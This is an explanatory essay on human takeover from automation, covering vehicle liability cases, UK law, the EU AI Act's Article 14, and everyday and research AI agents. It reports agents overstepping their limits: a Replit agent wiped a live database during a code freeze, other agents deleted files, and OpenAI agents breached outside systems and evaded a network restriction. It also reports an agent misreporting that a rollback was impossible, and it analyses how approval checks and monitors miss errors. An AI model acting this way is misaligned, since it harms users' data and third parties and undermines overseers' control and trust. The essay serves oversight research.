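### The Benavides verdict against Tesla

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot system on. Autopilot was a Level 2 system, so he was supposed to watch the road throughout. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light, and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the vehicle, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

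McGee admitted that he had been careless and said he had trusted the car to brake if something was in its way. Lawyers for Benavides's family and Angulo argued that Tesla had exaggerated what Autopilot could do and had let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for. Tesla replied that McGee had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control, and that no car available in 2019 could have prevented the crash.

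In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It valued the harm at about $129 million, and Tesla's share came to about $43 million:

*0.33 × $129 million ≈ $43 million*

The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in *punitive damages*, which are meant to punish a defendant and discourage others, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. McGee had already settled with the families.

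Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. A federal appeals court could still reduce or reject the award, so the verdict is better evidence of what a jury may decide than of what the law requires.

The verdict contradicts the strongest version of the moral crumple zone, in which the operator takes all the blame. It fits the experiments better, since the jury blamed the driver more but still blamed the company. The fault percentages also don't fully reflect what Tesla owed, because more than 80% of that amount came from punitive damages, which did not depend on McGee's 67% share of the fault.

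In 2023, two other juries, both in California, had found Tesla not liable for crashes that the plaintiffs blamed on Autopilot. The facts varied from case to case, and many other cases end in private settlements, so a few verdicts can't show how often manufacturers pay. They are also little guide to Level 3 cars, whose drivers are allowed to look away from the road.

### Can human oversight make a bad system acceptable?

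Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that a human backup can do harm even before an accident, by making it easier to approve a system that nobody should use. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that call for a person to oversee decisions such as who gets a public benefit or how long a defendant stays in jail.

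He argues that people usually can't do what these policies expect of them. In the studies he reviews, people often defer to an algorithm's mistakes or overrule it when it is right. He also argues that the policies reassure the public and officials anyway. An agency can answer complaints about an inaccurate algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. The agency then has less reason to fix or abandon the algorithm, and the person takes the blame when a decision turns out badly.

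Suppose a city wants to use software that wrongly flags one in five benefit claims as fraudulent. The council would probably reject the software if it stopped payments by itself, so the city promises that an official will review every flag. That promise makes the software acceptable, but the official has two minutes for each case and sees little besides the software's score, so most of the mistakes still get through.

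One reply is that this shows a need for better oversight rather than less. An official with an hour to review the full file and no penalty for disagreeing with the software could catch many of the mistakes. Sometimes a person who can listen to an explanation is also the only protection against a rule that makes no sense for an unusual claimant. Removing the official would leave the bad software in place and give the claimant nobody to talk to about the decision.

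Green's own proposal partly accepts this. He would let an agency rely on human oversight if it could show evidence that the oversight worked, and if the public could review the case for using the algorithm at all. Nuclear regulators already require something similar when they ask whether different crews can repeatedly complete an emergency action in time. Green's objection is therefore strongest against laws that require a person to be present but don't require anyone to test what that person can do. How far it applies to the EU AI Act's human oversight requirement depends on how regulators check that oversight.

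His evidence comes mainly from officials who have minutes or days to decide, so it doesn't directly measure emergency takeovers. But a driver or safety operator usually has less time to question the machine, so the first step of his argument is more plausible for them. At Uber, the operator's presence let the company justify braking rules that would have been indefensible in an empty car.

### Britain's immunity for the user-in-charge

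Lawmakers can try to prevent a moral crumple zone by deciding in advance who is responsible. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which applies in England, Wales and Scotland, does this for some self-driving cars. Under the Act, the person in the driving seat is a *user-in-charge* while an authorised self-driving feature is in control and the person could take over.

A user-in-charge can't be prosecuted for offences that result from the way the car drives itself. If the car speeds or goes through a red light, the company that obtained its authorisation has to answer to the regulator, which can fine the company or withdraw the authorisation. The company also commits a crime if it gives regulators false safety information or hides safety information from them. Under a separate 2018 law, the car's insurer compensates the victims of a crash that happened while the car was driving itself, and can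 then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

The immunity has limits. The user-in-charge must still be fit to drive, so it remains an offence for them to be drunk. They also keep a driver's other duties, such as making sure the car is insured and children wear seat belts.

#### When does the immunity end?

When the car signals the person to take over, a *transition period* begins. The immunity lasts until the period ends or the person takes control, whichever comes first. After the period ends, the law treats them as the driver even if they have not taken control.

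Suppose a car gives its user 10 seconds to take over. If it drifts into another car after 6 seconds, while the user is putting down a book, the user is still immune from prosecution. If the same thing happens after 12 seconds, the user may be prosecuted, even if the car is still steering itself to a stop.

The Act tries to make this fair by requiring the government's rules for authorising cars to aim for a transition period long enough for the user to prepare and take control. The car must keep driving safely during that time and deal safely with a user who never responds. If the user misses the deadline, the car should therefore stop, though possibly in a traffic lane.

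Some attentive people will still miss the deadline. In the earlier example of older drivers who were reading, about 1% would not have touched the controls within 10 seconds, so they would lose their immunity before they started driving. The deadline would have to be longer for those drivers, or the courts would have to distinguish a slow response from ignoring the demand.

Taking over quickly also carries a legal risk. A user who grabs the wheel after 3 seconds becomes the driver at that moment, but Pipkorn and colleagues found that drivers' attention to the road took at least 15 seconds to return to normal. A court could make allowances if the car handed over control in a dangerous situation. But the immunity still depends on who has control of the car, even if that person does not yet understand what is happening.

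Nobody in Britain can rely on the immunity yet. It applies only to cars authorised under the new process, and the government still has to settle many of the detailed rules. Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, and the government aims to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

### Does shifting the blame make the backup more capable?

A driver with legal immunity needs as long as any other driver to look up, understand the traffic and reach the pedals. The British Act may spare that driver an unfair conviction, but it can't prevent a crash unless it also leads companies to change their cars.

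Threatening the backup with punishment has limited value too. It may discourage a deliberate choice, such as watching television at work. But the risk of losing her job did not stop the Uber operator, perhaps because she knew that supervisors rarely checked. The vigilance studies that Bainbridge cited suggest that punishment also can't make a person stay alert for hours while nothing happens.

Liability is more useful when it falls on the people who decide how much time and what help the human backup gets. After the Tempe crash, Uber made the backup more reliable by putting a second person back in each car and installing a camera system. If operators looked away from the road for several seconds, the system alerted them and sent a report to their supervisor. Uber also left Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second delay, and let its own software brake hard even when braking could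 no longer prevent a collision, so a failure by the backup would do less harm. In Uber's simulation of the crash, its newer software began braking more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact.

Uber resumed testing with these changes in December 2018, before the prosecutor had decided whether to charge the company and almost two years before the operator was charged. The operator's conviction therefore can't have caused the changes. Public reaction, the loss of permission to test in Arizona and fear of lawsuits may all have contributed, but the NTSB's account doesn't separate their effects.

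Making companies liable until the transition period ends can also encourage them to demand that the driver take over whenever their software is slightly unsure. Drivers who get many unnecessary demands may start to ignore them. Regulators could discourage overuse by counting the demands and holding companies responsible for those that come too late or without good reason.

They could also test the transition period with the people likely to find it hardest, such as an older driver reading a book or a tired driver at night. If a company can choose a period that suits the average driver, the slowest drivers will become legally responsible for the car before they can control it.

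## Could people take over from AI agents in everyday use?

An *AI agent* is a program, usually built on a language model, that works on a task by taking actions on a computer, such as running commands, editing files, changing databases and sending messages. People use agents to write software, tidy documents and look things up, and they often do something else while the agent works. If the agent goes wrong, the person who set the task is usually the one expected to take over, much as the Uber operator was in Tempe.

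### How an agent differs from a car

A mishap that a software developer described on Reddit in 2026 shows why this role is hard. According to Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026), he asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to make 11 repairs to his tools for analysing stock options. It completed the first ten correctly. The last was to rebuild a test folder, where he could try out changes on copies of his files. The agent began by emptying the old version, but 614 of the folders inside were links to his real files, and the agent followed them. In 103 seconds it deleted 48,218 files that it wasn't supposed to, along with the roughly 7,300 it was meant to remove.

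At an even pace, that is about 470 wrongly deleted files a second. Drivers in the takeover experiments took 2.72 seconds on average to touch the controls. In that time, the agent would have wrongly deleted nearly 1,300 files.

The deletion also looked normal until its effects appeared, because emptying a test folder is routine. Only someone who remembered the links would have recognised the danger. By contrast, a driver whose car is drifting towards a barrier can see the problem before the car hits it.

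Some of an agent's actions are final, such as sending an e-mail or publishing a file that strangers then read. A company can also start a hundred copies of an agent almost as easily as one. Because the copies share a model, they may all make the same mistake at once, much as one power cut made many of Waymo's taxis request help at the same time.

Agents are easier to deal with than cars in one respect. Unlike a car crash, a change to a file or database can be undone if the computer saved the earlier state.

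### Four separate tasks

Taking over from an agent can involve noticing that something is wrong, stopping the agent, repairing the damage, and doing its work by hand until the agent is safe to use again. A driver who grabs the wheel of a drifting car in time stops the automation and takes over its work in one movement, and has nothing to repair. With an agent, different people may do these tasks days apart, and they can succeed at one and fail at the next.

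The agent itself alerted the developer to the deletion, displaying a message that told him to stop and read because it had broken something. By then it had finished deleting, so it was too late for him to stop it. Repair was difficult because Git, the program he used to keep earlier versions of his files, stored its records on the same computer, and the agent had damaged those too. The names of thousands of files survived, but not all of their contents, and he had no copy anywhere else.

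People can intervene without switching an agent off. Herrmann distinguishes between pausing an automated process, taking over detailed control of it, and changing a rule or threshold while it continues. For instance, someone worried about an agent could withdraw its permission to delete files but let it keep reading them. He also argues that people must be able to review what a system is doing before they can control it.

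### Can people catch a bad command before it runs?

The obvious way to help people notice errors early is to make the agent ask permission, as Claude Code originally did before writing to a file or running a command. *「11回止めたのに本番DBが消えた」 AIエージェント“6つの暴走”と、人間の承認を増やしても防げない理由*, an article on the Japanese technology site @IT, reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless.

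In a more informative experiment, Anthropic gave 1,053 testers a session with the agent and replaced one of the requests with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% of those who saw the command early in a session caught it, compared with about 5% of those who saw it after 50 or more requests. This resembles the decline in attention that Bainbridge described, although the testers had to click on every request rather than just watch a screen.

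Anthropic tested *auto mode* on the same commands. In this mode, a separate program checks each action before the agent takes it and blocks risky ones. The agent then looks for another way to do the job, but if it keeps trying the blocked action, the system asks the user. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%) and did not get worse in longer sessions.

Adding a person to auto mode would help only slightly if people caught the same share of whatever it missed:

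*1,053 − 937 = 116 missed commands*

*116 × 0.136 ≈ 16 more caught*

The combined success rate would be about 90.5%. People might do better, because auto mode interrupts them less often and they may look harder at the few requests they see. The testers may also have cared less about the outcome than someone whose own files were at risk.

Anthropic's usage data are consistent with the experiment. Unrequested harmful actions at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database appeared in 6.3% of cases with manual approval and 2.4% of cases with auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves, and those who approved every step may have been doing riskier work. Anthropic also makes the product and has a commercial reason to prefer fewer interruptions. It made auto mode the default on several paid plans in August 2026.

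The 89% may also overstate how well the checker would do against the agent's own mistakes. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, argues that AI systems trained on similar data tend to share blind spots, so that a checker misses the very errors that the system it checks is likely to make. He proposes measuring this with a ratio:

*ρ = miss rate on the agent's own errors / miss rate on errors planted independently*

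If the two systems fail independently, ρ is 1. The checker missed 11% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic planted. If ρ were 2, it would miss 22% of the agent's own errors. That is still far less than the 86% that the testers missed, but the experiment didn't measure ρ. The command that emptied the developer's test folder looked harmless and might have got past both kinds of check.

People share blind spots too. Ghanem cites an experiment in which 27 programs, written independently by different people, failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. He adds that a person who reads the machine's answer before forming a view is no longer an independent check.

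### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software conference SaaStr, was building a product with an agent from Replit, which offers online programming tools. He had declared a *code freeze*, a period when nobody is supposed to change the program. According to @IT, he told the agent 11 times not to make changes. The agent still wiped the live database and destroyed more than 1,200 records, after reasoning that recreating the tables was the cleanest fix.

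Lemkin wrote afterwards that the agent had told him a *rollback*, which returns a database to an earlier saved state, would not work. He tried one anyway and got the data back.

A quicker reaction would hardly have helped him, because an agent can delete a database in seconds. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* mentions another agent that deleted a company's database in 9 seconds in April 2026. A rollback helps by giving people more time, since they are bad at reacting within seconds but quite good at fixing a problem over days. Without a saved copy, the loss is final as soon as the agent deletes the data. If the company keeps a copy for 30 days, its staff have up to 30 days to notice the loss, work out what happened and restore the data.

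The law professor in the same article, William Baude of the University of Chicago, had asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes and gone to lunch. He came back to a message that it had accidentally deleted a year's notes and his current syllabus. No alarm could have brought him back in time to stop the deletion, but he did not need one because the files were later recovered from Dropbox, an online storage service.

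A backup has to work and be out of the agent's reach, which the developer's Git records were not. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes how the Swedish version of *The Challenge* lost a finished season. Sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that an AI agent with access to the production server had deleted it. The backup system failed. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor" instead of AI. Both accounts could be partly right, since somebody presumably gave the agent its access and somebody was responsible for the backups.

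Restoring even a good backup erases whatever people have done since it was made. If a company backs up its database every hour, a rollback loses half an hour of work on average. Backups also can't help with errors that go unnoticed for longer than the copies are kept. If a company keeps copies for 30 days and an agent slowly corrupts customers' addresses for two months before anyone notices, every copy will contain errors.

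After the deletion, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically keep the database developers experiment on separate from the live one. He also promised a mode in which the agent could plan and discuss changes without making any. The separation is probably more useful, because it protects the live data even if the agent ignores an instruction to leave it alone.

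Ghanem makes reversibility one of five criteria for how much an agent may do by itself. The others are how serious the consequences could be, how urgent the action is, how easily someone can verify it, and how exposed it is to attackers. On this basis, an agent could edit a draft freely but would need approval to delete the only copy. The user would see far fewer approval requests, and each would deserve more attention.

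### When noticing takes days or weeks

Two incidents at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, show how long people can take to notice a problem. Both involved agents the company was running internally, without all the safeguards in its public products, so they are an imperfect guide to everyday use. But OpenAI has more expertise and better monitoring tools than most of its customers.

In July 2026, during tests of their hacking ability, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In June, an agent researching medical spending had gained access to non-public files on a statistics website run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

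| | Hugging Face | Medicare |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' activity | 11–13 July | 18 June |
| Affected organisation reports a breach | 16 July | Had not noticed one |
| OpenAI learns that its agents were involved | 20 July | 11 August |
| OpenAI notifies the organisation | 20 July | 10 September |
| Time from start to notification | 9 days | 84 days |

OpenAI's incident report shows that its staff had several chances to notice the problem sooner. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity. Staff traced it to a test of the agents' hacking ability and decided they did not need to stop the run. After another alert on 5 July, they took an internal system offline the same day, but the tests resumed on 7 July. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether its own data was affected. Staff connected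 OpenAI's agents to the attack only after another alert on 19 July.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier signals as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts, in hindsight, that some of them could have triggered an earlier response. The staff on duty in June saw unusual behaviour in a test designed to provoke it. On 5 July they dealt with the damage they could see and put the system back to work without a full diagnosis, much as happened with the repair to the Lion Air jet before its fatal flight.

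OpenAI did not notice the Medicare access for 54 days. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the company recorded the access during a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates the discovery to 11 August. The agent had finished by then, so a stop button would have been useless.

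OpenAI then took another month to send the warning, which took several days to reach the right people. The company e-mailed it at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, Australian time, to an address where the public can report security problems. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, read it almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the e-mail arrived. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the government's inquiry would also examine why government systems had not detected the breach.

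Sheer volume makes agents hard to supervise. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that had been in contact with one another around the time of the Hugging Face attack, some 700 of which took part in it. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. A person reading one every 30 seconds would need about 580 hours, or nearly 15 working weeks, to read them all.

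Three investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. They had about 1,300 very long records of what individual agents had done, and they delegated much of the reading to other AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Bainbridge worried that an operator can't check a computer that decides faster than a person can follow. The METR investigators couldn't read the records unaided even after the event.

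### Doing the work by hand

The professor could have corrected his page numbers by hand in an afternoon. The Swedish production team had to re-edit an entire season from raw footage, which had survived the deletion. They could do this because television editors still have the necessary skills, but the programme missed its release date.

The problem gets worse when agents do a large volume of work. Suppose a company's agents process 5,000 invoices a day and an experienced clerk can process 60. If the company has to switch the agents off, it needs 84 clerks to keep up. If it has kept 6 to handle unusual cases, they can process 360 invoices a day, so the backlog grows by 4,640 a day. The clerks can still pay the most urgent bills, which is a form of graceful degradation, if they can tell which bills are urgent without the agents' help.

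The same company might restore its records from a backup within an hour but have nobody left who knows how staff used to pay the invoices. As in the control rooms Bainbridge described, the first generation of supervisors will have done the job themselves, but later ones may not have.

### Errors that people caught or reversed

However, people have fixed some problems that the agents could not. Lemkin recovered his database because he did not believe the agent's statement that a rollback was impossible. An automatic response that relied on that statement would not have helped.

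OpenAI's staff also acted quickly once they knew where to look. On 20 July they found passwords for Hugging Face accounts among files that the agents had stored, and told Hugging Face. It replied that it had already replaced two of the passwords after its own breach. By comparing such details, the two companies worked out that they were investigating the same attack. Nobody had written a procedure for connecting the two organisations' problems, and people are still kept in reserve for this kind of reasoning.

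OpenAI began stopping the tests shortly after its staff looked into the alert. Finding and shutting down everything related took longer. The company reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the family of models mainly responsible, and on 25 July it ended all training and use of the research model. It found and shut down one more version on 29 July.

Everyday successes leave much less evidence than failures. If users approve 97% of requests, they will refuse six a day from an agent that makes 200. Some of those refusals must prevent real damage, but prevented damage rarely makes the news. The 143 testers who refused the dangerous command show that people sometimes catch an obvious error, even if most miss it.

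Ghanem thinks people should keep two roles, neither of which requires a fast reaction. The first is halting a system as a last resort, because the system can't be relied on to stop itself if every automatic check might be compromised. The second is deciding what the system is supposed to achieve, because a machine can only check its work against a goal that somebody has given it.

### What Article 14 requires

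The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets rules for *high-risk* AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess who should get a loan. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with anything unexpected;
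- remain aware that people tend to rely too heavily on automated output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or ignore, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Article 14 does more to secure stopping than it does for the other three tasks. Its demand for a safe state matters because an agent that stops after taking money out of one account but before paying it into another has made things worse. Databases handle this with *transactions*, groups of changes that either all take effect or all fail. A stop button for an agent needs a similar mechanism.

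The article does less to ensure that people notice problems. It says that people must be able to detect anomalies but sets no deadline, so the 54 days that OpenAI took to find the Medicare access would not exceed any limit in it. It also does not set a test of whether a typical employee can spot a typical fault, a weakness that Green criticises in other oversight rules. A company could meet the wording by adding an approval button, which Anthropic's experiment suggests might achieve little late in a working day.

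The right to reverse an output helps with repair only if reversal is technically possible. Article 14 doesn't require backups. Article 15 mentions backup plans as one way to make a system robust, but leaves the choice to the developer. Neither article requires a company to keep enough trained staff to do the work by hand.

An amending law that came into force in July 2026 postponed the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts.

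Many everyday agents will probably remain outside the rules even then. Tidying a developer's folders or renumbering a professor's notes is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so Article 14 would not have applied to either deletion. The professor got his notes back because he happened to keep them in a folder that Dropbox was copying.

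## Could people take over research that AI systems run?

AI companies now use agents to help develop their next models. The agents write training code, run experiments and diagnose crashed runs, and one researcher may supervise several at once. If the agents go wrong, people may have to stop the work, judge which results to trust, or continue it by hand. Stopping is the easiest of these, because pausing most research does no harm.

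### How much of the research do AI systems do?

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, although Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

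In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude as without any AI. Such estimates are weak evidence. METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey Anthropic had used in a February risk report provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and how it framed the questions.

In September, Anthropic published a measure that also covers research. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the measure uses a scale from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without a person. Claude "leads" a task (AL4) when it completes most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.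 More than 90% of the work was at AL4 or AL3, the level where the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction, and none was at AL5.

At AL4, a human supervisor corrects the AI's course and approves the result. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that the definition of AL4 does not require the supervisor to understand the work.

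OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August, agents in its research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. People still set the research priorities, and they intervened at least once in over half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours.

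OpenAI's next goal is to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could choose its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision.

The two companies' figures can't be compared, because Anthropic estimates how much of its work falls at each level and OpenAI counts hours and interventions. Both companies also assessed themselves. An intervention can be anything from a hint to a complete takeover, so OpenAI's figure doesn't show how often researchers had to do the task themselves. The figure does suggest that until this summer researchers were following many of the longer tasks closely enough to step in.

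### Stopping the work

Companies save copies of a model during training, so they can usually stop a run and resume it from the last copy. Research with robots is a partial exception. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) notes that restoring a robot's earlier software does not repair an object it has broken.

OpenAI stopped part of its research on 20 July 2026, after it discovered the attack on Hugging Face. It shut down the service its training ran on, then restored it with much tighter restrictions. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success) on its latest models intended for release. Some other work resumed under stronger controls, while the rest stayed paused.

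On 7 August, OpenAI moved work on a new model called Astra to more secure systems because of early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Use by other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

We can work out from these figures how much the total changed. Suppose the Astra-class models had been using 100 units of computing power. They lost about 59 units, and the other models gained 85% of that, or about 50. If 50 units was a 17.2% increase, the other models had been using about 293:

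*total before = 100 + 293 = 393*

*total after = 41 + 343 = 384*

Total use therefore fell by only about 2%. The restrictions were meant to secure Astra, so the small drop doesn't mean they failed. But a company that stops work on one model can continue its research on others at almost full speed. OpenAI says discussions about the pace of AI should consider where computing power goes.

Anthropic said at the end of August that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. OpenAI stopped again in September, after an agent in a training run got round a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. It stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

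These pauses show that AI companies can stop research without first knowing everything that went wrong, though a pause can't undo harm already done.

A company that pauses alone may lose customers and staff to rivals that carry on. In June, Anthropic called for a verifiable global mechanism to slow or temporarily pause the development of the most advanced AI, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Fortune (2026) noted that the company, valued at almost $1 trillion, was then preparing to sell shares to the public.

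There is little agreement on who should decide whether to slow or stop. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for government regulation and a broad slowdown in September. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia argued that companies would set a safe pace on their own, and President Trump rejected new rules. Better technical means of stopping would not settle this disagreement, because the companies already know how to stop.

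### Judging the results

Once the work has stopped, somebody has to decide which results to keep. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested how well agents do research and whether experts can tell how well they did it. They used the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model has changed.

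For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model usage, and extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), giving one a 2 and the other a 1.

The agents did all the engineering, including repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. But they abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small tests, and never fundamentally changed direction again. AI reviewers noticed many of the flaws that the human experts later found, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

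Two papers are too few to show how often agents fail at research. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Repeating one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results, but both companies have since released stronger models.

The experts recognised bad work, which is encouraging for human takeover. Viet Nguyen, one of the graders, saw that an agent had tried a few signals without success and then concluded that no such signal could work. But he and his colleagues had already spent months on the same question. A researcher who gives a question to an agent usually hasn't answered it first, since the point is to save that work.

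Reviewers without this advantage are less reliable. Kirgis and colleagues describe two experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had separate committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions to accept or reject.

Research is easier to judge when a score defines success. In April 2026, Anthropic had agents work on using a weaker model to supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours of work.

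It was easy to see that a score of 97 was higher than 23, but the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models, and the score could not have shown this. Although people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, they still had to find out whether a high score was useful.

#### What happens to code review?

Much of the judging in AI development consists of reading proposed code changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied how this reviewing changed at a medium-sized software company after its chief technology officer told engineers to double their output with AI. The study analysed 196,212 proposed changes by 802 developers.

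| | Before the push | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes proposed per developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

The company had also grown, so the total number of changes rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose by only half. For every 100 changes that developers used to propose, they now proposed 310. The number that no person reviewed went from 11 to about 99:

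*0.11 × 100 = 11*

*0.32 × 310 ≈ 99*

The number with a written comment also rose, from about 39 to 65, so reviewers were doing more careful work than before, but they still fell further behind.

Even so, developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes. This is good evidence for the view that automated review can replace much of human review. He and colleagues caution that their measures miss many defects and give little indication of how easy the code will be to maintain.

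The result also may not carry over to AI research. The company sells customer-support software, and its clients are likely to complain if a feature breaks. A mistake in training code may affect only how a model behaves, months later, and people may not connect the two. Bodkin and colleagues warn that such flaws can be impossible to detect in the finished model and expensive to correct, because the model has to be retrained. They also found that in leading open-source AI projects, people wrote fewer review comments per line of code as output grew.

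Anthropic has an AI reviewer read every proposed code change. Anthropic checked old code and found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its Claude website. People had missed all of those bugs, so the AI reviewer is a useful addition to human review, but it would still have missed the other two-thirds.

The same problem arises with the agents' behaviour. Around 30,000 agents were at work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, and software screened each action before it happened. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that the software blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or over 21,000. According to Mint, a second system flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review, and about 50 of these go to people.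 A small team can study 50 cases carefully, but whether this protects anyone depends on how well the software chooses them.

### Continuing the work by hand

Suppose a company no longer trusts its agents and wants its own staff to continue what they were doing. The port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, shows how much there may be to read. Porting a program means adapting it to a new language or system while keeping its behaviour the same. This port covered 535,496 lines of source code in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. At an illustrative speed of 400 lines an hour, reading that much would take:

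*535,496 / 400 ≈ 1,340 hours*

Reading all the code would take one engineer about 33 working weeks. In 11 eight-hour days, the engineer could have read about 35,000 lines, or less than 7% of it. Twenty engineers could read all of it in under two weeks, but each would know only a twentieth of the program.

One reply is that nobody needs to read every line. The port is supposed to do what the old program did, so engineers can run both on the same inputs and compare the results. To fix one fault, an engineer needs to understand only the affected part and whatever depends on it. If that is 2% of the code, reading it takes about 27 hours. If the port turns out badly, people can keep using the old version.

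This reply is convincing for a port, because the old program supplies the right answers, but new research has nothing similar to compare with. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents provided a script that reproduced all their results, so anyone could confirm the numbers. The experts still rejected the papers because the conclusions did not follow from those results. To continue such a project, a person has to know why the agent chose one experiment over another and what it had already ruled out.

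People may also lose the skills they would need to take over. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood the concepts less well, and were worse at reading and debugging code, than those who didn't. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that he barely looks at raw code any more. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and they realise they no longer know what they have been doing. These individual remarks don't show how common the problem is, but both people work at the companies where it would matter most.

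Researchers are also helping one another less. OpenAI reports that fewer people now attend the sessions where its specialist teams help with faulty experiments, because agents solve many of the problems. One team has stopped holding the sessions. If OpenAI switched off its agents, researchers would have to take their questions back to teams that had moved on to other work.

If a company couldn't rely on its newest agents to run research, it could usually go back to an older model that it understands better, or let agents suggest experiments but not run them. In August, OpenAI's researchers switched much of their computing power to other models within a week. Research would slow down but continue. Staff would have to work entirely by hand only if the company had lost trust in all its agents, for example because an undetected fault might affect every model trained with the same code.

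### Asking for understanding before the work starts

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that safety cases should come before further training runs for the most advanced models. A *safety case* is a documented argument that a system is safe, like the one carmakers are expected to provide under the 2026 UN rules. Under the proposal, people would have to understand the system before the work starts, much as designers of a nuclear plant must plan its grace period before anyone operates it.

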